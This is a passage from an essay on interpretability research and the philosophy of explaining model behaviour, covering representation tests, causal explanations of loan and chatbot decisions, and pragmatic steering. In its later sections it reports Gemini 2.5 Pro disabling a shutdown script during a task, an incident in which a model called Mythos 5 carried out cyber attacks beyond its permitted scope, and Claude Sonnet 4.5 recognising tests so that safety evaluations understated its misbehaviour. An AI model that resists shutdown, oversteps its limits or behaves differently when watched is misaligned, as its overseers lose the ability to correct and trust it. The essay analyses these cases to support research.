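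Researchers could run the missing experiment by making copies of the model, each trained without one family of exercises. Cost is one obstacle, and the behaviour may not appear in a copy small enough to be affordable, or in an ordinary test. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

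There may also be no single root cause. If thousands of texts and exercises each contributed a little, an accurate explanation would be a long list of small influences. An engineer who can adjust the mix of training data could use such a list, though it would disappoint anyone hoping to find one mistake to correct. Anthropic's interpretability team still includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among its aims (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

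### What an internal state stands for

Even a complete history of how a state arose might not settle what it represents. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding set out the three conditions for representation that came up earlier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate them in a form that researchers can test for a pattern of activations $h(x)$ and a property $Z$. If $Z$ is the harmfulness of a request, the tests might look like this:

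| Condition | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | $h(x)$ shares enough information with $Z$ for a probe to read $Z$ from it | A probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones |
| Use | Removing that information makes the model worse at its task | The model no longer refuses harmful requests reliably |
| Possible error | Copying $h$ from an input that has $Z$ into one that lacks it predictably makes the model treat the second as having $Z$ | The model refuses to give a cake recipe |

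The last two conditions require interventions, so these methods can show much more than a probe alone. But if nearly all the harmful requests in the experiment were illegal, the same activations would also meet all three conditions for illegality.

An interventionist can separate the two with new prompts, as in the earlier refusal example. Some philosophers would still object that meaning depends on history, and that a state represents whatever it was selected for tracking. On that view, we can't settle what a state means before we know how it arose, so an experimenter who studies only the finished model lacks part of the evidence.

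One could also ask for less than a precise meaning. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) asks what would justify saying that a model knows that Paris is the capital of France. A database that stores this sentence and looks it up has explicit knowledge, and the entry helps cause the answer. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule. The answers of an image classifier that always labels cats and dogs correctly may fit a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slit pupils equally well, but the classifier may use neither rule.

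Budding places tacit knowledge between the two, following a 1990 account by the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a structure inside it that guides its behaviour, even though nobody could find the rule by inspecting the system. Davies set three constraints. Roughly, semantic description requires that the inputs and outputs can be described in terms of meaning, syntactic structure requires that the processing responds to some structural property of the inputs, and causal systematicity requires that a single internal cause accounts for all the cases the rule covers. Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet these constraints. Budding argues that transformers can, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do.

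Her discussion draws on Meng and colleagues' work on editing facts in a language model. After they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it wrote that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. This suggests that a single structure underlies several of the model's answers. Later findings weaken the case, since edits often fail to carry over to reversed questions and implied facts. The model may instead have tacit knowledge of a narrower rule about how to continue texts that name the tower first.

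Budding also allows for a stronger sense of "tacit", in which a structure guides behaviour but cannot be described in terms of meaning, even in principle. If language models contain such structures, researchers could still use interventions to find them and measure their effects, but there would be no answer to what the structures represent.

### Reasons and remedies

The same explanation can be enough for one person and useless to another. Baron holds that a person understands why a model gave one output rather than another only if they correctly believe that some particular thing caused it, so finding an explanation satisfying is not enough. Someone who understands can also draw correct conclusions about similar cases, but an explanation that merely sounds familiar may not help them do this.

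Understanding in this sense is partial if a person has correctly identified at least one cause, and full if they have identified all of them and added no false ones. Baron therefore distinguishes two guarantees a method might offer. Basic causal certification means that everything the method reports is a cause. Complete causal certification means that the method also reports every cause. Searching for the nearest input with a different answer provides only basic certification.

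Suppose a bank approves loans for applicants who score at least 60 points, and one applicant scores 50. Every extra £1,000 of income would add one point, and belonging to a different ethnic group would add 6. The bank correctly tells the applicant that £10,000 more income would have been enough. Changing ethnicity alone gives only 56 points, so testing one feature at a time reveals nothing wrong. But a different ethnicity together with £4,000 more income would also have reached 60. Baron calls a factor like ethnicity in this example part of a cause.

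The bank's explanation is enough for an applicant who wants a remedy, since they need only one change within their reach, but it doesn't help them decide whether to contest the decision, because it omits the factor that would give them grounds. Whether the remedy works also depends on facts outside the model. If the applicant takes a better-paid job in another city, their address and savings may change too, and the bank's model may use both.

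The same difference arises with a chatbot. If it refuses to answer a nurse's question about a drug, she may be satisfied to learn that it answers when she deletes the word "overdose". But if she suspects that the chatbot treats people who write in her dialect differently, that explanation doesn't help her, even if it is accurate.

Baron proposes supplementing the search for the nearest input with direct interventions on each factor, however far the resulting input is from the original. This is sensible for a few features. But 20 features already form 1,048,575 groups that could be changed, without counting the different values each feature could take, and a prompt of several hundred words has far too many to check exhaustively. Someone who suspects a specific factor can instead vary it along with others and see whether the output reverses. A single reversal would confirm that the factor can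 matter, but finding none would be only moderate evidence that it doesn't.

### What outsiders can test

All of this assumes that the person who wants the explanation can run the experiment. With a closed model, an outsider can usually change only the text, so answers to questions about mechanism and origin depend on what the developer chooses to examine and publish. The loan applicant often has even less access, since the bank may not let anyone submit altered applications.

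Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. Anyone can read it and suggest a better edit, but testing the edit requires the same model under similar conditions. The models in the incidents ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's released models. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three main incidents. An outsider who continued the transcript through the public service would therefore probably learn more about the classifiers than about the model.

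Outside investigators can get more access by agreement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it.

Researchers without such an agreement can study open models. These work well for testing methods, but studying them is a poor way to explain the behaviour of a particular closed model, because even models from the same company can differ greatly. Mythos 5, for example, was an outlier among Anthropic's models.

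### Whether an explanation has to describe a mechanism

Someone who had tried every possible edit to the transcript would know exactly what makes Mythos 5 stop, but many philosophers of science would say that this person still lacked an explanation. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, which capture what a system does, and explanatory models, which identify the parts, activities and organisation that produce that behaviour. Craver and David Kaplan later proposed that at least some of the variables and dependencies in an explanatory model must correspond to actual components and causal relations in the system.

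By this standard, experiments on prompts alone do not explain a model's behaviour, though on Woodward's account they do, because they answer questions about what would have happened under other conditions. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", but it also matters in practice. Knowing the model's parts lets one predict what happens when a part changes, for instance after further training, which a record of the effects of prompts does not.

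Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the stricter view. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that meet four requirements:

- They concern the network alone, and not the larger system of tools and sampling around it.
- They refer to things that really exist in the network, so a convenient fiction won't do.
- They trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, without gaps.
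- Evidence could show them to be false.

Their case rests on how networks generalise. A network that has learned real regularities in its training data must contain structure that reflects those regularities, and they argue that this structure is itself an implicit explanation of the network's answers. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps, and not only its outputs, match the network's.

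They acknowledge that how precise an explanation should be depends on its use, since guaranteeing safety requires more precision than rough steering. Every method also relies on assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that concepts are sparse and linear. A low-level account may not lead to a higher-level one, just as it isn't generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics. The programme also depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn.

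Ayonrinde and Jaburi's first requirement matters a great deal for real incidents. Mythos 5 acted through tools over nearly 1,900 steps, and compacting its context changed what it acknowledged. A perfect account of how the network computes one token would leave out much of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations of whole systems are valuable and suggest that a separate field might develop to provide them.

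*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that draws on the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience, treats mechanistic explanation as one form among several. It classifies explanations by the level of organisation they describe, their mode of analysis, the span of time they cover and how widely they generalise. It applies this scheme to research on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and grokking, where a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after memorising its training examples.

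Grokking shows why one might want such a scheme, because it has different explanations that don't compete with each other. A complete diagram of the finished network would explain how it solves new examples but not why this ability appeared so late or so suddenly, which is a question about training. A theory of learning might explain why many kinds of networks grok without identifying any component in them.

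The broader scheme seems better suited to the gaps discussed here, because it places questions of origin and mechanism at different points and neither has to count as a failed version of the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is more useful for judging a particular claim, because its requirements indicate what a paper should have shown if it claims to have found a mechanism.

### Control without explanation

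The two largest interpretability teams to change course recently did so for practical reasons. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned away from trying to almost completely reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recommends starting from a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal, and using the simplest method that succeeds at it.

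One of their examples needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems and had been told that a shutdown would interrupt them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

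The edit alone doesn't establish that the model was confused, though confusion is a plausible explanation and the edit is a good remedy. A model somewhat inclined to keep going might also obey such a firm instruction, just as Mythos 5 usually stopped when its summary included an instruction not to attack. To tell these explanations apart, one could reverse the ranking of the instructions, or state the priority just as clearly but less forcefully.

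Their other main example did use activations. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. This was a valuable warning that the tests had stopped working, whatever the vector represents. But the 8% is a reliable estimate of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test only if subtracting the vector removed the suspicion and little else.

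Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months over its long-standing aim of fully understanding how networks work. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors will increasingly have to examine activations. The team still does some basic research on model cognition and how training generalises.

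*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that such a policy will displace research aimed at understanding. Methods that examine a model's internals take more resources than simple prompting but have to beat it on the same scores, so only work that improves a score survives. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a tool that fails, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. A commenter on the DeepMind post made the related point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful.

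Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to continue it. They also have evidence against assuming that interpretable methods generalise better. They expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to perform better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

Medicine has precedents for control without explanation. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) discusses an argument by the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood, but trials showed that both drugs were effective. London concludes that we should also judge algorithms by how well they perform. Buijsman replies that an algorithm that takes over a doctor's role should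 be compared with the doctor, who decides what to prescribe and can give reasons for the choice, rather than with the drug, which doesn't make decisions.

A difference that matters more for steering is that human bodies change very little from one decade to the next, so a trial of aspirin remains informative for a long time, while developers replace their models within months. A new model may recognise tests that the old one did not. A steering vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5 has to be derived and tested again for each successor and each new kind of situation. An explanation of why it worked might carry over. But London also describes treatments that doctors chose because of a convincing theory and that later proved harmful, so an explanation deserves no more trust than a vector if neither has been tested on new cases.

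The two camps may disagree less than they appear to, since Nanda and colleagues count a correct, falsifiable prediction as success at a proxy task. Researchers could test the steering of Sonnet 4.5 with such a prediction. If they know which signs of a test the model responds to, removing those signs from a new set of exercises should produce about as much misaligned behaviour as subtracting the vector does. If the two rates differ widely, either the list of signs is incomplete or the vector changes something besides the model's awareness of being tested.
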